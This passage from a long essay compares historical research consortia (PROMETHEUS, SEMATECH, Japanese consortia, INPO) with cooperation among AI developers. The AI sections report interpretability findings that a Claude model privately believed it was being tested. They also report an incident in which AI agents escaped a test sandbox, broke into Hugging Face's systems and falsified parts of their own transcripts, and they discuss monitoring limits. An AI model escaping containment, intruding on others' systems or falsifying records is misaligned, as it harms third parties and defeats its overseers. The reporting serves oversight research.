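*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such method, which trains two copies of the model under study. The first learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the second learns to rebuild the original activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies more the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. Leaving important information out of a description makes the reconstruction worse, so the descriptions become more informative over time.

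When Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other means. Anthropic now uses such tools to monitor models in service, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

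Google DeepMind had already made a similar change. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues, reported that their team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems it could solve directly, using experiments to measure progress.

As in Sweden, people inside the organisation that ran the research moved it towards work that would produce results sooner. But the branch's directors imposed the new direction on the Linköping group, whereas the interpretability teams present the change as their own scientific judgement. Short-term research also makes more sense in AI than it did in road transport, because developers replace their models within months and a danger may arrive before a ten-year project ends. Anthropic's team has kept some basic research, on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

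The parallel is weakest on who benefits. The victims of a cyberattack by an AI model are often not the developer's customers, so they are in much the same position as the pedestrians. Yet attacks on real people and systems are among Anthropic's reasons for shortening its horizon, so it made the change partly to prevent harm to outsiders. Lindsey's account is the company's own, and it is too early to say how much outsiders will benefit.

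Research aimed at understanding a model completely may suffer. Two leading company teams turned away from that goal within about a year. A joint programme in which rival developers let their own research leaders choose the topics would probably favour early results too. Someone else would have to fund the longer-term work, and would need models to study.

### What can outside researchers study?

Universities are the obvious place for research that companies find too slow. In PROMETHEUS, they could do much of it with their own equipment. The Munich group, for example, had its own test car and vision software. The most capable AI models, by contrast, run on their developers' computers, and the developers decide what outsiders may do with them.

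The most generous offer so far is access to the models. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), OpenAI promised 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free use of its frontier models. By 10 August it had received more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 researchers. It planned to choose the first 10,000 researchers by lottery, about 15 per cent of that maximum, and to hold further rounds later. The free access runs through 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*), and OpenAI will then decide whether to renew it.

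The offer may help a biologist or a mathematician a great deal. It is less useful to someone who studies the safety of the model itself, because ordinary use shows only what the model writes, and interpretability researchers need its activations.

Anthropic has given outsiders some help with that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, together with finished versions of their tool for popular open models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect. University researchers can use these to test and improve the method, but not to examine Claude, because the release does not include Claude's activations. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a dataset the company offers on how people use Claude. This is helpful for social research, but again the developer has chosen what to provide.

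Company researchers also have the advantage of working with models months ahead of those available to the public, according to *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier and Chandar, 2026). The article cites OpenAI's estimate that its median researcher has AI agents doing the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for each day of human labour. Frazier and Chandar, who defend their own decision to stay at universities, also describe colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas for the companies. These departures matter because any joint programme would need university scientists who do not depend on the developers.

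In *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?*, Hammersley (2026) gives the example of Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic who used Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing open problem. Hammersley stresses that Alpöge had the company's most advanced models and tools. However, the public could also use Claude Fable 5, which makes the case weaker evidence of unequal access.

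An incident at OpenAI in the same month is more relevant to safety. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and the agents' message board. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

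The investigators could not question the main model involved, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either, so the company was not simply denying outsiders access that its staff had. Even access to the activations might not have settled the matter. As Henry notes, Google DeepMind's team had written that most existing interpretability techniques struggle with large models that act over long periods in complex settings, which is a fair description of what happened.

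Even so, the investigators were in a weaker position than the university groups in PROMETHEUS. If Daimler-Benz had lost interest in autonomous driving, Dickmanns's group could have kept working with its own car and software, as long as it found funding. Researchers who lose access to a frontier model have to study a different one, however much funding they have.

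## What did PROMETHEUS produce, and how much came from cooperation?

The carmakers showed their Common European Demonstrators at the closing meeting in Paris in October 1994. The University of Portsmouth lists twelve of them, numbered 1 to 10, with no number 8 and four devices under number 2. The list contains only names, so some of the purposes below are inferences, as is the last column.

| Demonstrator | Purpose | What it depended on |
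|---|---|---|
| 1. Vision enhancement | Helping the driver see in the dark or in bad weather | The car's own equipment |
| 2. Monitoring of road grip, visibility and the driver's state; lane keeping support | Warning or assisting the driver | The car's own equipment |
| 3. Collision avoidance | Detecting obstacles and other traffic, and steering or braking to avoid them | The car's own equipment |
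| 4. Cooperative driving | Exchanging warnings and coordinating movements between cars | Compatible equipment in other cars |
| 5. Autonomous intelligent cruise control | Keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead | The car's own equipment |
| 6. Automatic emergency call | Summoning help after an accident | A rescue service able to receive the call |
| 7. Fleet management | Directing commercial vehicles | The fleet operator's control centre |
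| 9. Dual-mode route guidance | Giving directions, probably with or without live traffic data | A supplier of traffic data |
| 10. Travel and traffic information | Telling travellers about current conditions | Traffic authorities |

Seven of the twelve could work in a single car on an ordinary road. Four relied on a service outside the car, so the carmakers had some reason to agree on common formats for them, because no rescue service would want a different receiver for every make. Only the twelfth, cooperative driving, needed compatible equipment in competitors' cars to be useful.

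### How VaMP and VITA-2 drove

The best-known exhibits were two self-driving Mercedes saloons, Daimler-Benz's VITA-2 and the Munich group's VaMP. Judging by their official numbers, 302 and 303, they seem to have been classed as collision-avoidance exhibits. According to Dickmanns, no other vehicle in the programme could drive itself by machine vision in three-lane public traffic. Nearly all the detailed evidence about the two cars comes from his group. However, the group presented the design at an international symposium in Paris that same autumn, where American and Asian engineers could compare it with their own work.

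VaMP had four small black-and-white cameras. A wide-angle and a telephoto camera faced forward, and a similar pair faced back. Each pair sat on a mount that could turn left and right. According to Dickmanns in *Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision*, the images had only 320 by 240 pixels, enough to observe the road and traffic up to about 100 metres ahead and behind.

The computers of the time were too slow to analyse every image from scratch, so the program predicted what it was about to see. It kept a model of the road, including its curvature and lane width, and of the position and speed of up to five vehicles in front and five behind. Before each new image it calculated where the edges of lane markings and vehicles should appear, and it searched only around those places. It then used any error to correct the model:

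corrected estimate = predicted estimate + K × (observed image position − predicted image position)

K determines how much a difference between the predicted and observed image changes the estimate, and it is larger when the camera is more reliable than the prediction. Suppose the program estimates that a car is 40 metres ahead and that the gap is closing at 5 metres per second. It processes an image every 0.08 seconds, so it expects a gap of 39.6 metres in the next one. If the bottom edge of the car then appears lower in the image than predicted, the car must be nearer than expected, so the program reduces its estimate of the distance and raises that of the closing speed.

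This method is a form of Kalman filter, which engineers already used in navigation. Dickmanns's group called its version the "4-D approach" because it modelled objects in three dimensions of space and one of time. Dickmanns estimated that feeding the predictions back made image analysis ten to a hundred times more efficient. The program did not have to store earlier images, and it could judge distance with a single camera. The most distinctive sign of another vehicle was the dark area underneath it.

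The computer also controlled the steering, throttle and brakes. Dyna-Vision's *Sedan car VaMP 1993*, a page on the group's website, describes an electric motor on the axle of the steering wheel and modified brake hydraulics. The program calculated one part of the steering angle from the curvature of the road ahead and another from the car's distance from the lane's centre. To change lanes, it used a standard sequence of steering movements and corrected deviations along the way.

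On one run near Paris, VaMP was following a bus in the right-hand lane when it detected that the middle lane was free and requested a lane change. The safety driver checked the traffic and gave permission by setting the indicator. As VaMP pulled out and accelerated, the bus pulled out too. VaMP eased off the throttle, followed the bus in the middle lane, checked the left-hand lane behind it and requested permission again. It then overtook the bus.

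VITA-2 also had seven extra pairs of cameras, one facing forward and three on each side. Dickmanns (2002) says in *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade* that several university groups contributed to VITA-2, so Daimler-Benz's car was more of a joint product than VaMP was.

The two cars drove at up to 130 km/h, the French speed limit, with guests on board. Dickmanns's figures for the total distance vary from "far beyond 1000 km" to "thousands of kilometers", both consistent with the usual figure of over 1,000 km. But the cars could drive this way only in good light and favourable conditions, and the vision equipment cost more than the car it was in.

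### The 1995 drive to Denmark

VaMP made its longest journey in November 1995, after PROMETHEUS had ended. The journey was part of CLEOPATRA, a follow-on European Community project in which the Munich group again worked with Daimler-Benz. The group had replaced many of VaMP's European transputers with American PowerPC processors, which were ten times as powerful, because the next generation of transputers had not appeared.

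The journey was partly a response to Carnegie Mellon University's NavLab 5, which had crossed the United States earlier that year. NavLab's computer steered for about 98 per cent of more than 5,000 km while a human controlled the speed, whereas VaMP's computer controlled both steering and speed.

Popular accounts generally follow the figures in Billington's trade magazine article *The Prometheus project* (2018): a 1,758 km drive from Munich to Copenhagen and back, a top speed of more than 175 km/h, and up to 158 km without human intervention. Dickmanns's publications broadly confirm these figures, with some corrections.

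The destination was a project meeting in Odense, well over 100 km from Copenhagen. Dickmanns reports that VaMP drove more than 1,600 km autonomously, about 95 per cent of the distance on which the group tried autonomous driving. *Best robot car so far*, a web page on the history of such vehicles, gives the autonomous distance as 1,678 km, which is 95 per cent of 1,758 km. Munich and Odense are roughly 1,100 km apart by road, so 1,758 km falls between the lengths of a one-way and a return trip. It is probably the distance on which the group had the system switched on.

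The top speed was 180 km/h according to *Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision* and 175 km/h according to Dyna-Vision's *Achievements with test vehicle VaMP 1994*. The longest uninterrupted stretch was close to 160 km, and four others exceeded 100 km.

Another widely repeated figure is an average of 9 km between human interventions. This appears to be the average distance between system resets, and the computer carried out more than half of those itself. The average between human interventions would then be more than 18 km. Many of the interruptions came at roadworks, where German authorities paint yellow lines that overrule the white ones. The two look the same in black-and-white images, so the human driver had to take over until the roadworks ended.

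The speed record also needs qualifying, because VaMP could not see far enough ahead to stop for an obstacle at 180 km/h. It could see about 100 metres, which a car covers in two seconds at that speed, but even hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, would take about 156 metres to stop it. Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* acknowledges that the safety driver was responsible for spotting distant obstacles at top speed. At the 130 km/h driven in France, the same braking takes about 82 metres, which is within the cameras' range.

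VaMP made more than 400 lane changes on the way, but its new vision system did not cover the road behind the car, so the safety driver had to decide when to change lanes. In this respect the car was less autonomous than it had been in Paris.

### What reached the market

Distance-keeping cruise control became the clearest commercial success. Dickmanns dates Mercedes's version, the DISTRONIC option on the S-Class, to 2000, although other accounts put it a year or two earlier. The carmakers chose radar over the camera technology that had made VITA-2 famous, because cameras still recognised vehicles too unreliably in changing light and weather. They improved the radar's signal processing to deal with false alarms.

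European carmakers were slower with lane keeping. Mitsubishi offered a camera-based system as an option in Japan in the late 1990s, and Nissan followed a few years later. DaimlerChrysler, the successor to Daimler-Benz, introduced a warning system in its Freightliner lorries in 2000 and its Mercedes Actros lorries in 2001. The system made a sound when the vehicle was drifting out of its lane. Odetics, which supplied the system, does not appear in the University of Portsmouth's list of PROMETHEUS partners.

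Hans-Hellmut Nagel, who edited the final report on German work in the artificial intelligence sub-project, had expected camera-based driver support to start slowly. In *Computer Vision for Support of Road Vehicle Drivers*, written in the mid-1990s, he found no established market for it. He speculated that 200,000 to 300,000 systems might sell each year at 5,000 marks apiece, possibly within five years. In its *Automated Driving Roadmap* (2015), ERTRAC, a European advisory body on road transport, listed lane keeping, collision warning and stop-and-go cruise control as current systems.

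Fridtjof Stein, a Daimler researcher who worked on PROMETHEUS, told Billington that the computing power that filled a car boot in 1994 had since shrunk to the size of a matchbox. Billington also credits the programme with directly influencing Daimler's cruise control, lane departure warning and automatic emergency braking. That is plausible, because Daimler kept the knowledge and some of the people. But we cannot tell from a veteran's interview how much later these products would have come without the programme.

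Some applications took much longer. Doctoral students in Munich worked on recognising moving people, which would have helped pedestrians, but the computers could not run their programs fast enough. Daimler-Benz researchers began teaching computers to read traffic signs, but in 2002 Dickmanns still knew of no such system ready for sale at a reasonable price. Automatic emergency calls became compulsory in new European car models only in 2018.

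Communication between vehicles was slower still. *Intelligent Transport Systems*, a European Union booklet from 2010 or later, says that warnings of intersection collisions and bad road conditions were still under development. It also says that cooperative systems need a common communication architecture, which the carmakers were working on in 1990. Volkswagen made car-to-car radio standard in the Golf around 2020, more than 25 years after the Paris meeting.

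### What needed rivals, and what did not

The products that needed the least cooperation reached buyers first. Distance-keeping cruise control was useful to its first buyer, but the value of warnings between cars depends on how many cars can exchange them. If a share *p* of cars have the equipment, both cars have it in *p*² of encounters between two cars, so equipping 10 per cent of cars covers only 1 per cent of encounters. The first buyers therefore pay for equipment that hardly works, which gives each carmaker a reason to wait for the others.

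A research consortium can solve part of this problem by agreeing on what the equipment should do. Cooperative driving needed these shared specifications, but they were not enough, because a consortium cannot make its members install the equipment in the same year.

Self-driving cars, by contrast, did not originate with the consortium. Dickmanns recalls that the German and American groups started independently and learned of each other's work only in 1984, at a workshop in Sicily. In 1987 his group's van, VaMoRs, drove itself for more than 20 km on an empty stretch of motorway at up to 96 km/h, as fast as its engine allowed. Dickmanns (2017) says in *Entwicklung des Gesichtssinns für automatisiertes Fahren* that the university did this work entirely on its own initiative.

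PROMETHEUS had planned to guide cars along motorways with buried cables. The success of VaMoRs and a 1988 test helped persuade the partners to use machine vision instead. In the test, a Daimler-Benz vehicle with the Munich system braked from 40 km/h to a stop in front of an obstacle. The German research ministry had funded the test under a separate project, so the Munich group and Daimler-Benz already had a way to work together without the other carmakers.

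The consortium did not provide permission to drive on public roads either. VaMoRs belonged to a military university and had a military number plate, so it needed no civilian permit. The responsible officer watched the group's progress for six years, then approved tests in public traffic from 1992, provided that three people were on board for safety. Dickmanns believes the group could hardly have reached its goal for Paris without this approval.

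PROMETHEUS contributed money, attention and a deadline. It paid for up to 20 of the university's staff at a time. It also gave senior managers a reason to take the work seriously because, as Dickmanns observes, no large carmaker wanted to lose touch with the latest technology. A director who watched a rival's car drive itself in Turin would have found it harder to cancel his own company's project. Rivals therefore did matter, although they supplied more competition than technical help. Dickmanns says that Daimler-Benz contributed nothing to his basic method, but he values its openness and its support for the field.

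Without the consortium, the Munich group would probably have gone on working with Daimler-Benz on a smaller scale and reached the same results some years later. Developments elsewhere support this view. Carnegie Mellon researchers crossed America without a consortium of carmakers. In Japan, the trade ministry worked with only Nissan and Fujitsu on its vision-guided car. Mitsubishi's lane system also suggests that driver assistance would have reached the market anyway.

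The institutional results owe more to cooperation. A single company could hardly have negotiated with the European Commission on behalf of the whole industry, as the PROMETHEUS partners did when they supported the creation of DRIVE. Even without PROMETHEUS, the Community wanted better use of its roads and might have set up a similar programme, but probably one with less work on vehicles. Both EUCAR, the carmakers' joint research body, and PROMOTE, the successor programme, also grew out of the experience of working together, although PROMETHEUS strengthened a habit of cooperation that already existed.

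### The carmakers' verdict and the American lead

In their 1994 paper, *Prometheus*, the thirteen companies called the programme a success. They were about to launch PROMOTE and were calling for closer cooperation with public authorities, so they had little reason to say otherwise. But their claims were fairly modest. They said they had tested technologies and produced tools for managing traffic, but that "decisions how to apply these tools have still to be taken". That is a reasonable result for pre-competitive research.

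It looks weaker beside Daimler-Benz's original target of halving road casualties before 2000. The first distance-keeping and lane-warning systems reached European buyers around 2000, and only in luxury cars and lorries, so they can have had very little effect on casualties in the 1990s.

The companies also said that PROMETHEUS had inspired research in the United States and Japan. Stein credits it with leading to the DARPA Grand Challenge, a series of races for driverless vehicles that the American defence research agency began in 2004. According to Nagel, the same agency had earlier influenced PROMETHEUS. Its Autonomous Land Vehicle programme of the 1980s, he says, revived civilian research on computer vision for vehicles, which stimulated the vision work in PROMETHEUS.

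Dickmanns describes a third route, through the military. His group parted from Daimler-Benz in 1996 and began working with the US Army Research Laboratory and other American partners on vehicles that could navigate minor roads and open country. He says successful demonstrations there helped persuade Congress in 2001 to set a goal that a third of American ground combat vehicles should be partly autonomous by 2015. DARPA then offered a $1 million prize for a journey of more than 200 km. If he is right, some PROMETHEUS research did help the Americans, but through a university group that no longer worked with Daimler-Benz.

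The Grand Challenge made vision less important, because the vehicles could follow closely spaced satellite waypoints and detect obstacles with lasers. Dickmanns considers this an easier task than the one his group set itself, but investment went to this approach. Google hired several engineers who had competed and started its own project in 2009. That project became Waymo, which opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

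Europe lost its lead even though a large research community survived the end of PROMETHEUS. Dickmanns counted the institutions that contributed to four international symposia on intelligent vehicles between 1994 and 2000. Of those that contributed work on road detection, 22 were European, 11 were American and 9 were Japanese. The count does not measure quality or funding.

The carmakers' commercial choices are a better explanation. After 1994 they wanted cheap, simple systems with fixed cameras and a single task, and nobody had settled who would be liable if an autonomous car crashed. Dickmanns wanted to work towards human-level vision, but he estimated that this needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, which would not be available before about 2010. A company that followed his advice would have paid for about fifteen years of research before it had anything to sell. Driver assistance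 made more business sense, and the consortium had no fund of its own to support Dickmanns's approach.

Daimler later returned to autonomous driving. In 2013 a Mercedes S-Class drove itself 103 km from Mannheim to Pforzheim, through 23 villages and the centres of two cities. Keller, Kaus and colleagues report that it used cameras, radar and detailed digital maps, and that its sensors were close to those in production cars. By then Google had been working on self-driving cars for four years.

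## Do research consortia of rival firms work in general?

The effect of PROMETHEUS is hard to measure because no comparable group of European carmakers stayed out. Other industries offer better comparisons. Some American chipmakers joined a research consortium in the late 1980s and others did not, and Japanese companies took part in well over a hundred government-sponsored consortia formed between 1980 and 1992. Economists have used both cases to estimate how membership affected firms.

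### SEMATECH, the American chipmakers' consortium

SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", began in 1987, after Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in the world chip market. Only American-owned firms could join, and it soon had fourteen members, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments. The Defense Department, which did not want to depend on foreign chips, paid just under half of SEMATECH's annual budget of about $200 million.

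According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), each SEMATECH member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2 per cent, while one with sales of $3 billion paid half of 1 per cent. Smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the fee. Members also lent engineers for six to thirty months at a time, and these made up about 220 of the 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas. Members continued to compete with one another in chips, since SEMATECH did not design or sell any.

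At first the engineers were wary of one another. William Spencer, SEMATECH's former chairman, recalled that one company had told its engineer to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet", according to the Institute of Medicine's *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011). He said the advantages of cooperation soon became clear, because the companies had all been working separately on the same problems.

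SEMATECH then began to shift spending from its own experiments to companies that make machines for chip factories. Projects with these equipment makers took less than $30 million of its budget in 1989 and about $130 million, more than half, in 1991. Rivals probably found it easier to cooperate on this work, because chipmakers buy many of the same machines, and a more reliable machine helps them all without revealing anyone's chip designs. Flamm and Wang explain in *SEMATECH Revisited* that the suppliers had their own organisation with a seat on SEMATECH's board. PROMETHEUS, by contrast, did not admit suppliers as members.

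The change also caused trouble. At first, equipment makers had to wait a year before selling jointly developed machines to non-members. Both groups objected, and SEMATECH dropped the rule in late 1991, although its members could still get new equipment six to nine months early. LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the consortium was giving cash to equipment companies instead of developing processes for more advanced chips.

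American chipmakers had regained the lead by the mid-1990s. Spencer gives SEMATECH some of the credit, but also mentions tariffs, exchange rates, trade barriers and changes in technology. He thinks the consortium needed stable funding, close ties to universities and, above all, the best people. Companies had to promote or reward the engineers they sent to Austin, who otherwise tended to leave for a competitor.

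### Did SEMATECH save its members money?

A consortium can raise or lower its members' research spending. Suppose ten chipmakers each spend $5 million testing the same new machine. If they run one test together, the total falls from $50 million to $5 million and they learn as much. But chipmakers may neglect research that their rivals could easily copy, and if they all agree to pay for it, spending rises. Irwin and Klenow call the idea that consortia cut duplicate work the "sharing" hypothesis, and the idea that they fund neglected research the "commitment" hypothesis. They argue that only commitment justifies a subsidy, since firms already have an incentive to save money by sharing.

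To find out which effect was larger, Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 American firms between 1970 and 1993. Six of these firms had belonged to SEMATECH. They controlled for permanent differences between firms, each firm's age and previous spending, and good and bad years for the industry. Membership was associated with a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in the share of sales spent on research. They took 1.4 points as typical and applied it to the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, which gives a reduction in research spending of about $300 million a year. Their estimates for profits, investment and productivity were much less precise.

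Flamm and Wang obtained some of the data and the computer code but could not reproduce many of the results. Two sets of columns had been swapped in the published article. When they reran one estimate, it fell from about one percentage point to a hundredth of a point, although another, which gave large firms more weight, stayed at 1.5 points. They found that 12 of the 71 firms had no direct part in making semiconductors. They added 46 firms and five years of data, but the estimates still varied a good deal with the choice of firms and years. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH had reduced its members' research spending "somewhat".

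The $300 million estimate therefore deserves little weight, though members' research spending probably did fall. Even a well-established fall would not prove that members got the same knowledge for less money, because spending would also fall if they did less research.

A better test came in 1996, when the government subsidy ended by mutual agreement. The members kept SEMATECH going and paid more than they had before. They were free to leave, so a substantial number of them must have thought the work was worth its full cost. Flamm and Wang also describe a study by John Horrigan, which found that SEMATECH's technical announcements raised the share prices of members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM, but had little effect on those of companies that only made chips. Some non-members seemed to benefit too, presumably because they could use some of the results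 without paying for them.

### Which Japanese consortia did best?

*When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) examined about 145 Japanese consortia. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office identified the types of patent that matched each consortium's goals. The economists counted members' patents of those types before, during and after the project, and compared them with the patents of research-intensive firms that had not taken part. Without this comparison, a consortium in a popular field would look successful just because all firms' patents were increasing.

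Participants did better than the other firms. Simpler comparisons implied large gains, but the gain was about 5 per cent in a stricter comparison that allowed for permanent differences between the firms in each project. That figure counts US patents, which are a rough check on quality because Japanese firms generally sought them only for their most promising ideas.

Ownership rules seem to have affected when firms applied for patents. Before 1990, many consortia had to own the patents that came directly from joint work. Participants' lead over other firms in patenting levelled off or shrank around the time a typical consortium was ending, then grew again. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms held back discoveries until they could patent them alone, but they allow that firms may simply have needed a few years to build on the joint results.

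The study's main question was which consortia worked best. Economic theory predicts better results where spillovers are large, meaning that each firm's research is useful to the others. Spillovers are hard to observe directly, so Branstetter and Sakakibara measured how similar the members' technology was. For two firms A and B, they calculated

closeness = (A · B) / √((A · A) × (B · B))

A and B list the number of patents each firm has in each field. The dot means multiplying the two firms' numbers for each field and adding the results. If firm A has 30 patents on sensors and 10 on engines, and firm B has 10 and 30, the top of the fraction is 600 and the bottom is 1,000, so their closeness is 0.6. Firms with the same mix of patents score 1, and firms with no field in common score 0. The economists measured product rivalry by using data on 591 markets to work out how often a firm competed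 with its partners.

Technological closeness was associated with better results in every test. The strictest test followed the same firms through different consortia and controlled for other factors that affected each consortium's results. One set of estimates implies that an increase in closeness of one standard deviation, a typical difference between consortia, raised patenting by about 14 per cent. A similar increase in product rivalry lowered patenting by about 8 per cent, but this result is less secure because it lost statistical significance in the strictest test and changed sign in a smaller sample.

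Consortia that did more basic research tended to produce more patents, roughly a third more for one standard deviation. The effect is large and statistically strong, but it relies on research managers' descriptions of 53 consortia, given when the projects had ended or nearly ended, so a good outcome may have influenced their answers. Centralised management made no clear difference, and the budget seemed to matter little. Branstetter and Sakakibara infer that design matters more than money, though they acknowledge that they could not measure each firm's spending accurately.

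By these standards, PROMETHEUS had mixed prospects. The carmakers had similar technology, and four of the seven sub-projects were for basic research, but the companies sold competing cars in the same countries.

Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that frequent participation in consortia raised firms' research spending and their productivity. SEMATECH seems to have reduced its members' research spending. Both results are possible because joint work can replace a company's own research or make more of it worthwhile. Flamm and Wang give the example of two companies, neither of which can afford the preliminary studies for a new product alone. If they split the cost, each may go on to pay for a project of its own that it would otherwise have dropped.

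More patents do not necessarily lead to more products. *The Effect of Participation in Government Consortia on the R&D Productivity* (Lechevalier, Ikeda and Nishimura, 2008) used measures of patent quality to study Japanese consortia for robot technology. Participation raised firms' R&D productivity, and the effect was much larger after the government redesigned its programmes in the late 1990s. But the first big project after the redesign, on humanoid robots, produced nothing that anyone could sell, and critics found its goals too vague. Later projects had more specific targets and brought in companies that might use the robots, such as security firms.

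Some robot makers were reluctant to join these consortia, probably because they did not want to disclose what they knew. Hitachi and Toshiba each joined seven of 17 government programmes between 1991 and 2005, but Toyota and Sony joined none.

### INPO and aviation's reporting schemes

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to prevent accidents. One of INPO's leaders later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, that by April and May many in the industry saw a need to "establish a mechanism to help each other focus on safety".

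INPO shares operating experience more than research. In the interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive explains that all the plants it oversees report the same data, so each can compare itself with the rest. When reviewers find a serious weakness, they document its causes and work with the plant to correct it. INPO also reports on accidents and equipment failures so that other plants can avoid them.

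The utilities took part because an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives this shared exposure as the reason they gave INPO authority to pressure its members. Claims Journal (2010) attributes INPO's success to chief executives' active involvement and to peer reviews that are harsh but private. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers also use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. INPO has occasionally gone further, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that it brought about the dismissal of two top executives at one plant owner by leaking damaging information to the regulator.

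American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent of the time by the late 2000s. Camacho also cites a 1998 MIT study that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. Federal regulation also changed after the accident, and operators gained experience, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

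Utilities were also unusually easy partners. In 1979 most of them had a regional monopoly and lost no customers by telling another utility how a pump had failed. INPO is now finding it harder to work with start-ups that are competing to develop new kinds of reactor. By April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. The executive told Gallier that developers understandably want to protect their intellectual property, and that INPO is drawing up non-disclosure agreements with some of them. Some start-ups may still join, since many have only designs so far.

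After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, a presidential commission recommended a similar institute for oil companies. It acknowledged that their industry was more fragmented and that self-regulation by business had a "highly checkered history", as Petroleum News reported. The commission found that peer organisations had improved safety in aviation, chemicals and nuclear power. In all three industries, a company needs public and government acceptance to stay in business, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

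Aviation relies partly on individual staff, who can voluntarily report mistakes and dangerous situations to a confidential database, as the World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) explains. In the main American scheme, NASA collects the reports and removes the names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, so pilots are safer reporting their mistakes than staying silent.

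Companies cooperate through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which industry, labour and government organisations set up in 1997. The team looks for patterns in data and reports to find hazards before they cause accidents. According to Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, the team decided early on that companies would not compete over safety.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) uses aviation and nuclear power as models for voluntary safety work among AI developers. Both are good precedents for sharing failure reports but weaker ones for joint research, which is a small part of what INPO and the aviation schemes do.

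### Who joins and who judges

Firms choose whether to join a consortium, which weakens every comparison between members and non-members. For example, a company that has just decided to double its research on sensors has more reason than others to join a sensor consortium, and it will file more patents even if it learns nothing there. Controlling for permanent differences between firms does not solve this problem, because the company changed its plans shortly before joining.

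Branstetter and Sakakibara call selection probably the greatest difficulty in measuring the effect of government support on commercial research. Irwin and Klenow tried to get around it by using company size as a factor that would affect membership in SEMATECH but not research spending, but it was of little use. Selection could also bias their results the other way. If firms that already planned to cut research joined SEMATECH to share costs, the consortium would appear to have caused cuts that the firms would have made anyway.

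If the firms with the most valuable technology refuse to join a consortium, the results come only from firms that were willing to share. A government that persuaded the others to join could not count on the same gains.

Many evaluations of consortia also come from their own members. A government survey found that executives of SEMATECH's member companies were generally satisfied, and Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million for about $17 million a year. When Irwin and Klenow asked all fourteen current and former members how SEMATECH had affected their research spending, only five replied. Three reported no effect, and two said they had been able to spend less.

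Independent scholars can also be generous in judging consortia. The book reviewed in Issues in Science and Technology admitted that European performance in high technology had deteriorated. But it gave Europe's joint programmes its highest marks for encouraging collaboration across borders, which a programme that pays companies to collaborate is almost certain to do.

The members' willingness to pay for SEMATECH without a subsidy is better evidence than their praise. Still, it shows only that the members gained, since companies would also pay to belong to a profitable cartel.

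### Conditions that recur

Firms usually joined because they faced a loss that none of them could prevent alone. American chipmakers were losing their market to Japan, and the PROMETHEUS partners had similar fears. Nuclear utilities feared an accident at another company's plant. Reactor start-ups that have not yet built anything have less to lose from such an accident, which may be one reason some are in no hurry to join INPO.

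Sharing also worked better when the research was not closely tied to the products that members sold. SEMATECH moved towards machines that all chipmakers needed, and Japanese consortia did best with basic research. The Japanese results suggest that the ideal partners have similar technology and different customers. Such partners are hard to find because firms with similar technology often make similar products.

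Most of the longer-lasting arrangements gave members a reason to keep contributing after the initial enthusiasm faded. SEMATECH charged a compulsory fee and required members to give two years' notice before leaving. Nuclear utilities have to consider how their insurers and regulator will react. PROMETHEUS gave its members much less reason to keep contributing, since each country and company controlled its own budget.

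Finally, someone senior had to care about the result. INPO depends on chief executives, and PROMETHEUS took up autonomous driving only once senior managers backed it. Paying fees does not guarantee that commitment, because a company can pay its full share and still tell the engineers it sends to keep quiet.

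## Why do rivals share research, and how do AI developers' incentives differ from carmakers'?

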